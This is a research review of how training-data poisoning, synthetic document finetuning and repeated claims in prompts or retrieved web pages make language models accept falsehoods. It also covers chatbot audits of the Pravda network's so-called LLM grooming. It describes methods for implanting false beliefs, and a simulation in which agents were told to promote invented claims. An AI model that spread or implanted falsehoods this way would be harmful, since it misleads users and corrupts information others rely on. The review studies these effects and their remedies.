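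In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 claims without implanting them, and trained a probe on all but one claim at a time. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the original training text and three of the five about earlier events. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model "disbelieves" a claim, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

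Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a more specific sign of disbelief using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words they make the model more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words often appeared when they gave an unmodified Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters a false claim. After the model was trained on 10,000 documents that supported the claim, the words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. They still appeared for false claims that the training had not covered, so the model had not stopped detecting falsehoods in general.

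Training on documents about a single false claim also made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as an "Ondari River". The models may therefore have accepted false claims partly because they had become more likely to treat anything as real, although the Jacobian lens results suggest that this was not the only reason.

Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether training could make claims in a prompt as durable as claims learned in training. They trained one model on documents about many claims, stating each claim in a marked place before its document, and then put new claims in that place. The model used some of these new claims almost as readily as models trained on them directly, but it gave them up more often when a user said that reliable sources disagreed.

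### Repetition and variety

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents to test how much text the models needed to accept a claim. Acceptance typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the models accepted most of the plausible claims in open questions and multiple-choice tests, but acceptance of blatant falsehoods kept rising with more documents.

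Adding documents increases both the number of repetitions and the variety of contexts. To separate these, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest variety, the documents were all paraphrases of one description. More variety hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions, but it made them much better at applying the claim in indirect reasoning. This is consistent with what O'Neill and colleagues found for invented facts, and with the referential account.

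Repetition could still replace much of the variety in the documents for plausible claims. With the number of training steps held fixed, the researchers could use substantially fewer different documents, and pass over them more often, without lowering acceptance of these claims. For the blatant falsehoods, however, acceptance fell. Replacing a single pass over 40,000 documents with about 20 passes over 2,000 lowered acceptance of one such falsehood in open questions from 80% to 50%.

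Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, made a similar comparison at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They kept the total at about 20.5 million tokens and made one, three, five or seven passes over the documents. In several experiments, three passes led to the best recall and the largest changes in behaviour, even though the model saw only a third as many different documents as in a single pass. Repeating the same text a second and third time can therefore be more useful than adding new text. However, even a few thousand documents present a claim in many settings, so these comparisons don't show what would happen if a model trained on thousands of copies of a single sentence.

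Slocum and colleagues began with documents that were vague, contradicted the intended description, or contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly improved the results a lot, while making the documents more realistic did little. We would expect this if a coherent falsehood is easier to learn than scattered, conflicting versions of one.

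### Plausible claims and credible sources

Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability that the model assigned to each false claim before training. This probability predicted well whether training would succeed, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of how plausible each claim was predicted success much less well.

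Blatant falsehoods could be harder to implant even if training affects every claim equally. If training multiplied the odds of each false claim by 50, a claim that starts at a probability of 30% would rise to about 96%, while one that starts at 0.1% would rise to only about 5%. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook made a similar argument about how people judge absurd statements. An equal effect would also explain why the blatant falsehoods needed more documents. It doesn't explain why a model would use a false law of gravity in one task and reject it in another. That pattern looks more like learning that depends on context.

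The researchers varied the documents' apparent credibility by attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no identifiable source, but surprisingly found no strong effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance of the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

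This seems to conflict with the experiments by Li and by Krasheninnikov, but their training text showed which sources were reliable. In the implanted documents, every source supported the same falsehood, so a model could predict the text equally well without learning anything about the sources. The null result is therefore most relevant to claims that the new text never disputes. A respected newspaper might still have an advantage if other documents contradicted its claims.

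### Preferring a falsehood without using it

Training can also make a model prefer a false answer almost every time without making it rely on that answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short statements about capital cities. For some countries, they added 1,000 statements naming the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models were given the same number of extra statements naming the right capital.

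The researchers then had the models play a guessing game that the training text never mentioned. Each round had eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best matched the answers. The following results are for four of the models.

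| Model | Direct preference for the false capital | False capital picked, true training | False capital picked, false training | True capital picked, true training | True capital picked, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

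After false training, Qwen3.5-9B gave the false capital a higher probability in nearly every direct comparison, yet its answers still led to the true capital in 96% of games. Across all eight models, false training raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The difference between games and direct comparisons is only partly due to the rule, which could correct any single wrong answer. On individual questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42% of the time, far less often than in direct comparisons.

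The narrow training text probably contributed. The statements about capitals used to train the small Qwen models followed only five sentence patterns, and Slocum's results suggest that models trained only on paraphrases of a claim answer direct questions about it well but are weak at using it indirectly. Højmark and Scheurer had the same problem with longer documents. Their models could recall an implanted claim when asked but often failed to use it in tasks, so the researchers sometimes wrote documents that resembled the tasks more closely.

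A test of preference can also miss a large effect. In another version of the experiment, two small Qwen models trained on 465 true and 500 false statements about each target country. Each model still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, the smaller model's per-token probability for the false capital rose from about a hundred-millionth of that for the true capital to 86% of it. A researcher who checked only which capital ranked first would have recorded no change, although some of the model's game decisions had shifted to the false capital. Since the numbers of true and false statements were almost equal, frequency matching would also predict a near tie.

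Correcting a model's direct answers did not always correct the decisions that relied on the same facts. Tian and Rizoiu took a Qwen model trained on false statements in place of the true ones and trained it again on the true capitals. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but only 10.8% of its games ended with the right city, slightly less than the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had started from truthful training scored 88.4% after the same correction. Only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital, so the false claim had mostly disappeared, but the model's yes-or-no answers had become nearly random. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones in training, the score after correction was 82.7%.

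### Small shares of misinformation in ordinary text

False text made up a large part of the training data in all these experiments, but misinformation about any one topic is usually a tiny part of a web-scale corpus. In a study closer to that situation, Alber and colleagues inserted false medical information into a widely used training dataset. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet, reports that even a small amount could produce harmful models. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, puts that amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data.

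In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is still 10 million tokens, twice the upper end of the range in which models came to accept false claims in Slocum's experiments. The comparison is rough because a model has more time to forget text scattered through pretraining than text seen in a short period of fine-tuning. But frequency matching depends on a claim's share of the text about the same question, and 10 million tokens could easily make up most of the text on a narrow medical topic. The study measured how harmful the models' output was, so it does not show whether they would rate the claims as true or defend them.

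Tian and Rizoiu tested real misinformation from Facebook at a share between these extremes. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text in which misleading passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. Arson arrests then came up in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

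Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of them. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, while passages that gave 183 but described the legal action correctly never led to it.

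The main result covers a single story and varied a lot between training runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers. The model may also have learned little about the arrests beforehand, in which case the posts filled a gap instead of displacing a fact it had already learned. Later training might remove some such effects, though Tian and Rizoiu cite earlier work in which some effects of false pretraining documents remained afterward.

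### Truth ratings after training

None of these experiments closely reproduces the task psychologists give people. A closer version would train a model on some false statements, then ask it in a new conversation to rate the truth of those statements and comparable new ones. It would also need ratings of something other than truth, such as importance. Repetition can make people like things more (the mere exposure effect), and a model might likewise give familiar statements higher scores of every kind. If its truth and importance ratings rose equally, that would be poor evidence that training had made the statements seem truer.

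This objection is weaker against Slocum's results, because a general preference for familiar text would not lead a model to design an oven program around a false temperature. The objection matters more for ratings and for comparisons between two answers. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compares truth ratings with other ratings in simulations of social media, but does not train the models on the repeated statements. No published study appears to have made that comparison after training, so it is still unknown whether training exposure affects truth ratings specifically.

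## Repetition inside a prompt

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) compared truth ratings with other ratings for statements repeated inside a prompt. They ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 times on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. They wrote 100 new statements for the experiment, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 statements and then another 32, half of which were repeats.

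The study used four six-point scales, for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). The design covered all sixteen combinations of first and second ratings of a statement, such as interest then truth, or truth both times. It could therefore distinguish a boost to truth ratings from a mere exposure effect.

### Giving a model a first encounter

Using two separate prompts could not have produced an effect, because GPT-3 retained nothing from one to the next. Griffin and colleagues considered fine-tuning GPT-3 on the statements, which would have changed its weights. They thought this worth investigating but did not use it, because it seemed more like asking people about facts they had learnt at school than about a list they had just read. They also considered adding the second task to the end of the first prompt. But GPT-3 rated long lists reliably only if it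 repeated each statement beside its rating, so every statement would have appeared twice before the second task.

They solved this with a new prompt that began with a summary of the first phase, followed by a request for the new ratings. The summary might include, for example, the fact that the model had earlier rated the interest of "Most frogs are green" as 2, quite uninteresting.

To describe the results, they fitted a line to each set of ratings:

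rating after exposure = rating when new + offset + tilt × (rating when new − 3.5)

The offset is the boost for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much the boost changes for each point higher a statement starts. When participants had first rated a statement on one of the other scales, the offset for truth was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. The tilts were −0.15 and −0.18, so statements that already seemed true gained less. On these lines, a statement rated 2 when it was new gained about 0.5 points for people and 0.8 for GPT-3. A statement rated 5 gained almost nothing for people and about 0.3 for GPT-3.

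GPT-3's boost from repetition looks twice as large as people's, but it varied a lot between statements and its confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.95, so the model may not have been more susceptible than people. Its judgments also differed from people's in other ways. For example, it rated "Spiders have exactly six legs" as definitely true, while people rated it 2 on average.

Repetition did not reliably raise overall ratings of interest, importance or sentiment in either people or GPT-3, which is good evidence that the effect in people is specific to truth. However, GPT-3's lines for importance and sentiment had significant negative slopes, so a smaller boost for highly rated statements is not specific to truth. Random error can produce some negative slope by itself, because a statement that happens to get a low rating once will tend to get a higher one next time.

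Truth ratings also didn't rise if participants had already rated the statement's truth in the first phase. In people, this fits the finding that judging a statement's truth when they first encounter it protects against the effect for a while. The reason may be simpler in GPT-3, because the summary already contained its earlier truth rating and the model could just repeat the number.

The summary may also have contributed to the truth boost. It showed GPT-3 each statement in full, whereas people had only their memory of it. It also included ratings, and a statement's being rated very important might make a model more likely to call it true. Listing the statements without their ratings would test this.

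### Repeated posts in a news feed

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* omitted the summary and presented Griffin's statements as posts in simulated social media feeds. The researchers told four newer models to act as users, who could comment on, share or ignore posts. Each model read five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other fifteen appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from one to seven. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings, using ten different sets of surrounding posts for each statement.

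The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences are statistically significant except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. The researchers conclude that repetition has a truth-specific effect on Gemma, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and that Qwen shows a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and rated repeated posts less interesting.

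The conclusion about Gemma is less secure than it appears from the table. The researchers also fitted a version of Griffin's line, which gives the boost for a statement that the model rated as neutral when it was new. This boost was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance in one of the two settings they tested, and 0.92 and 0.82 in the other. The gap in the table is probably larger because Gemma rated new statements higher on importance than on truth, and highly rated statements gained less.

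The boosts of about one point are also hard to attribute to repetition alone. Any comment the model had written about a post was still in the conversation, so a model that had praised a post may have given it a high rating to match. The surrounding posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the differences between the statements. Repetition, rating scale and choice of model together accounted for only 6%.

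All four models are small. The three open ones have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is a small member of its family. The researchers chose small models because they run quickly enough for large simulations. The results show that a boost in one model need not appear in another, but they are weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

### Majority and repetition in retrieved text

A claim may appear in several of the web search results in a chatbot's prompt because several people support it, or because one person's text is repeated. Schuster and colleagues tested these two cases separately in 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

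The study used 7,440 pairs of short tables about invented people, buildings, organisations and similar subjects, with the tables in each pair differing in one detail. For example, a civil registry might give a woman's year of birth as 1987 while a social media user gave it as 1986. Because the woman does not exist, the model had to choose between the two years without prior knowledge of the answer.

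To measure the influence of the sources, the researchers asked each question with and without their names:

source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

If a model gives 1987 a probability of 50% without the names and 60% with them, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Many models favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

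Without repetition, most of the models preferred government sources and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then made the social media claim outnumber a conflicting government claim in three ways, and measured how much the models' preference shifted.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.90 |
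| One copy of the table, naming both users | 6.17 |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.04 |

A second copy of the table shifted the preference by 30 points, even when it came from the same user. Naming a second user without copying the table shifted it by only 6 points. Whenever there were two copies, all 13 models favoured the social media claim.

A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, because a second person's agreement adds some evidence and a second copy of the same post adds none. However, two names above one table could look like a joint report, which might deserve less weight than two separate reports. The experiment measured which of two answers the model gave a higher probability, and did not test whether the model judged the repeated claim to be true.

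Repetition can also override facts that a model knows. *Memory vs. Context?* tested this by putting a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, before a question about the capital. After one copy of the statement, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters favoured the false capital 29% of the time. After two copies, Pythia models of every size did so in 85% to 97% of cases, and further copies added little.

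The wording of the question can matter just as much. With a single false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when asked an ordinary question, but gave it in 95% of cases when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. An experiment that uses only one form of question may therefore overestimate or underestimate how easily repetition sways a model.

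### Paraphrases and unsigned assertions

Web pages rarely repeat each other as exactly as these tables and sentences do. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models with web text on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The models answered from memory and then received up to ten documents that opposed their answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

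Paraphrases reversed more answers than different documents did in all four models. In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, paraphrases reversed 76.5% of answers and different documents reversed 67.6%. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 69.8% and 62.9%. When Llama-3.1-70B was given only one or two documents, different documents reversed more answers, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

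This may be partly because the dataset averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so the sets of paraphrases may often have been larger than the sets of different documents. Paraphrases also had less influence when the prompt already contained one document on each side. Different documents were then more effective on the Llama model, but not consistently on the others.

Repeating a claim can change a model's answer even when the claim has no source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. The models then saw six lines that all asserted the same wrong option, in the form "The answer is B", and answered again. They changed 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check and 19.7% when it contained six neutral reminders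 instead of the assertions.

Attributing each line to a numbered person lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of the effect remained when there was nobody to conform to, although studies of conformity in models often interpret such changes as a response to social pressure. The 66.5% figure comes from comparing six assertions with none, so it doesn't measure repetition alone. In separate tests that varied the number of lines, Hu and Qu found that repeating one line could be more persuasive than adding new speakers.

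### Copying, relevance and imitation

The simplest explanation for these results is copying. Language models readily continue patterns in their input, so if "London" has followed "The capital of Poland is" twice, it is a likely continuation the third time, even though it is false.

A model might also treat repetition as a sign that a text is relevant. Writers tend to repeat what matters, and someone who puts a claim in a prompt six times probably wants the model to use it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that the models of the time relied heavily on a website's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people find important, such as scientific references. This is only indirect support, because relevance to a question is not the same as repetition.

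Models may also show the effect because they imitate people. If people treat familiar statements as truer, their writing may contain traces of this, and a model that predicts how a person would answer could reproduce it. Griffin and colleagues call this a "parrot" explanation. They also consider whether something like fluency operates inside the network.

Copying best fits the results from the smallest models. *Memory vs. Context?* also tested denials, such as the statement that the capital of Poland is *not* London. The smallest Pythia model favoured the denied city in 97% of cases, about as often as when the prompt asserted it. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters favoured the asserted city in 51% of cases and the denied city in 9%, so it was using more of the sentence than the city's name. The paper tested only single denials, so a repeated denial might still make the larger model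 favour the wrong city.

Word-for-word copying also cannot explain why paraphrased lines change models' answers. When Hu and Qu worded each of the six lines differently, models still abandoned 65.9% of their correct answers. The rate fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that did not exist, such as E in a question with options A to D. Hu and Qu take this to mean that the model needs a real option to switch to, but their scoring considered only the letters of the available options, so it could not detect a model copying the E.

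In a more informative test, they kept the six lines identical and changed only a short description of where the lines came from. Models often changed their answers when the lines were attributed to a person, a database or a retrieved reference, but much less often when they were described as an unrelated random string. The difference must come from how the prompt presented the lines, which favours the relevance explanation over simple copying.

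Copying explains even less about the truth ratings, because the repeated posts in the news feed contained no rating to copy. Imitation of people could explain the results for GPT-3, whose average ratings rose with repetition only for truth, as people's did. It fits Qwen poorly, because Qwen rated repeated statements as more important, which the people in Griffin's experiment didn't do. The models may arrive at their ratings in different ways.

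An experiment with the cake claim could help separate these explanations. One prompt would contain five copies of the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, another five denials of it, and a third five copies of an unrelated sentence about house number 450. The model would then complete a recipe and rate the truth and importance of the claim. If the model copies from the prompt, all three prompts should make 450 more likely in the recipe. If it treats repetition as a sign of relevance, the denials should make 450 less likely and the house number should have little effect. If it imitates people, repeating the claim should raise its truth rating but not its importance rating, and the boost might shrink when the model has to give a fact-checker's verdict instead of a survey participant's opinion.

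### Reducing the influence of repetition

Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but most models did not fully return to the preferences they had shown without it. The largest Llama model was an exception.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts that contained a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. The training minimised

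loss = 0.2 × D(prompts without repetition) + 0.8 × D(prompts with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original model gave without repetition. The part for prompts without repetition preserves the model's usual preferences, and the part for prompts with repetition penalises the copy for reacting to the extra table.

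The researchers trained the model on examples whose sources were newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points, but it also weakened the model's preference for a government source over no source from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The researchers tried this remedy on only one small model, and the test used the same kind of tables as the training, so the remedy may work less well on ordinary web pages.

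Naphade suggests removing duplicate evidence before it reaches the model, and retrieving documents that disagree. Removing duplicates needs no training, but Schuster and colleagues point out that it is difficult in realistic search systems and should take the sources into account. If two laboratories independently publish the same measurement in nearly the same words, a filter that keeps only one report discards evidence.

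### Reasoning models and frontier models

Most of these experiments used small models that answered immediately. Naphade also asked models to reason step by step, which changed the average probability of their answers by only about half a percentage point. But Naphade asked for this reasoning after the models had answered, so they may have been justifying their answers instead of reconsidering them. Schuster and colleagues did not test step-by-step reasoning.

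Earlier results on larger models are mixed. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* cites one study in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 resisted false information that researchers inserted repeatedly, and another in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion supplies arguments as well as repetition, which may explain the difference.

In the closest test on recent large models, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of AI agents using ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 (*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*). Some agents were told to promote an invented claim, and they published articles supporting it on a simulated web. The others exchanged messages, kept notes and searched that web. Agents that accepted the claim published more articles, which others could then find.

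In the most susceptible network, 96% of the agents without such instructions accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell when the promoters stopped but their articles and the other agents' notes remained. Refuting the specific claim worked better than general precautions, but the most effective measure still left acceptance at 27.8%, down from 84.4%.

These agents saw each claim many times, but they also saw new arguments and apparent sources for it, which can be reasons to accept a claim even without repetition. The experiment shows that large models can adopt a falsehood that dominates the information around them, but not how much repetition contributed. No one seems to have tested this directly yet by comparing repeated statements with similar new ones on a current frontier model.

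### Using a claim without treating it as known

A claim in the prompt can change a model's answers without the model treating it as background knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger put false claims in the instructions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and asked questions that depended on them. The model often used the claims but almost always cited the prompt as their source. They counted an answer as belief only if the model used the claim without citing the prompt in its reasoning or its answer. On simple questions, 9% of answers met this standard. The share rose to 86% after they trained the model to accept claims from the prompt, using documents about 10,000 other claims.

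The low figure for the untrained model is consistent with the signs of disbelief Sutradhar and Roger found in its activations, and with Slocum's finding that models often drop claims made in the prompt when challenged. But Sutradhar and Roger did not vary how often the prompt stated a fact. With more copies, a model might cite the prompt less often and show fewer signs of disbelief, or it might only become more likely to give the repeated answer. Schuster's measure cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a model that chooses the repeated birth date may only be reporting the date that appears most often in its input.

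## Chatbots and claims repeated across the web

Most chatbots can now search the web, so a false claim that many pages repeat can reach them through search results as well as through training. The best-documented attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

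Few people read the network's sites, and one English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the network's real targets were language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether ten chatbots repeat the network's claims (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). It used 15 false claims, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. For each claim, one prompt asked about it neutrally, another assumed it was true, and a third imitated someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% gave no verdict.

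Of the chatbots' answers, 56 linked to Pravda articles, and some of those answers refuted the claim. Since about 151 answers repeated a claim, at least 95 did so without linking to the network. Many of these may have come from the two chatbots that never show sources, and other chatbots may have found the same story at the outlets the network copies. The audit shows that chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, but not that they would have answered differently without the network.

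NewsGuard also regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The following figures come from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated a false claim | Refuted it | Gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 51% | 31% |
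| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 | over 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard blames web search for the rise between the two Augusts, because chatbots stopped declining to answer and started drawing on unreliable pages. But refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among answers that gave a verdict, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figure. The rate had been only 20% a month earlier. The January 2026 audit used just ten claims, so one or two unusually persuasive stories can change the average considerably.

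The rates behind the averages also varied widely between products. In August 2025, they were 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to Euronews (2025).

### A study with much lower figures

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, a few weeks after NewsGuard published its Pravda audit. The researchers put 13 questions to four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five matched obscure stories from Pravda sites, such as a claim that the Pentagon runs 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

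Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four did both. Of the other 30 answers with Pravda links, about two thirds called the claims unverified or connected them to disinformation, while the rest presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

### How the prompts affect the result

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 34% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a truth judgment, with the question "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and an instruction to start with yes or no. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which already contains the falsehood, so a chatbot had to challenge the user to avoid repeating it. Six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the claim.

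Responses to prompts that imitate a propagandist are even weaker evidence of what a model treats as true, since the prompt may be a request for a script that presents the claim as fact.

Malign prompts raised the average in NewsGuard's test of voice assistants. ChatGPT repeated false claims in 13 of 60 answers and Gemini in 14 of 60, but with malign prompts alone the rates were 50% and 45%. If a third of the prompts were malign, ChatGPT repeated false claims in only 3 of the 40 answers to neutral and leading prompts (about 8%), and Gemini in 5 of 40 (about 13%). Those rates are much closer to the ones Alyukov and colleagues found.

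Scoring rules also affect the reported rate, though probably less. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* describes a 2024 NewsGuard audit of 570 prompts, in which 152 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The rate is 32% if the answers with disclaimers are counted and 27% if they are not.

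The two Pravda studies also covered different chatbots, and by April a web search could find NewsGuard's refutations of some of the claims. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that NewsGuard miscounted. Neither study sampled the questions people ordinarily ask, so neither can show how often users get false answers.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A search on such a topic may return mostly unreliable pages. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions: 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure Pravda stories. None appeared in the 96 answers about well-known claims. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broad questions.

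This is reasonable evidence about which questions bring up Pravda pages, although it rests on only three broad questions, and Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links. It explains the false answers less well, because Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. Gemini may have relied on other pages or its training, or invented the answers. The researchers think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots supported the same false claims.

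A data void and deliberate seeding can also occur together. If a propagandist invents a laboratory in Armenia, the only pages about it may be the propagandist's own, whereas thousands of false pages about NATO troops in Ukraine would appear alongside extensive news coverage. Frequency matching would also lead us to expect the laboratory claim to mislead chatbots more easily. But neither study varied the number of pages, so in a data void a single article might mislead a chatbot as easily as a thousand.

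Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods on widely covered subjects. In June 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian outlet News.com.au, both of which NewsGuard rates as generally reliable, had reported the claim. Publishing a correction does not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about them.

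### Results from the summer of 2026

The most recent results are more favourable to chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots with web access answered one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. About three quarters of the 180 answers refuted the falsehood. The rest included muddled answers, such as ones that affirmed a claim and expressed doubts several paragraphs later, so fewer than a quarter failed completely.

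The experiment also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. Chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse overall than the links. Google's summaries refuted most of the stories, but those in Microsoft's Bing refuted fewer than half.

Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context. The first objection is fair for everyday use, but it doesn't affect the comparison with search engines, which were given the same questions. It is hard to tell whether chatbots have improved since 2025, because the NPR experiment left out malign prompts and used different stories. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that, in a separate audit of six chatbots, accuracy on emerging news was fragile when prompts were imperfect.

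### Claims that arrive through search

A link to a Pravda page is good evidence that a chatbot's search found the page, in which case the page's text was probably in the prompt. A story's date can also be evidence of a search. One story in the NPR experiment blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June 2026, weeks before the test. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, so a chatbot that could describe the story had almost certainly found it by searching.

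A chatbot that accepts the premise of a leading question may have taken the claim from the question rather than from a web page. Auditors could check this by asking about equally plausible events that no website has reported. NewsGuard, NPR, and Alyukov and colleagues all used claims that were already circulating, so their audits cannot show how much the answers were due to web pages and how much to a general tendency to accept what the user assumes.

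Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* by choosing the search results given to the models. They asked four older models which country various disputed territories belong to. Supplying articles from a country's state media shifted the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Compared with no retrieval, state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in 2. Because the articles contained arguments as well as assertions, these results show the influence of retrieved sources in general. The controlled experiments with copied tables are better evidence that repetition itself matters.

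### Claims that arrive through training

Audits that count links cannot detect claims a model learned in training, because its weights don't record which page a claim came from. A direct test would be to turn off web search and compare versions of a model trained with and without the Pravda pages. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial chatbots, so they look for traces of the pages in public data and open models.

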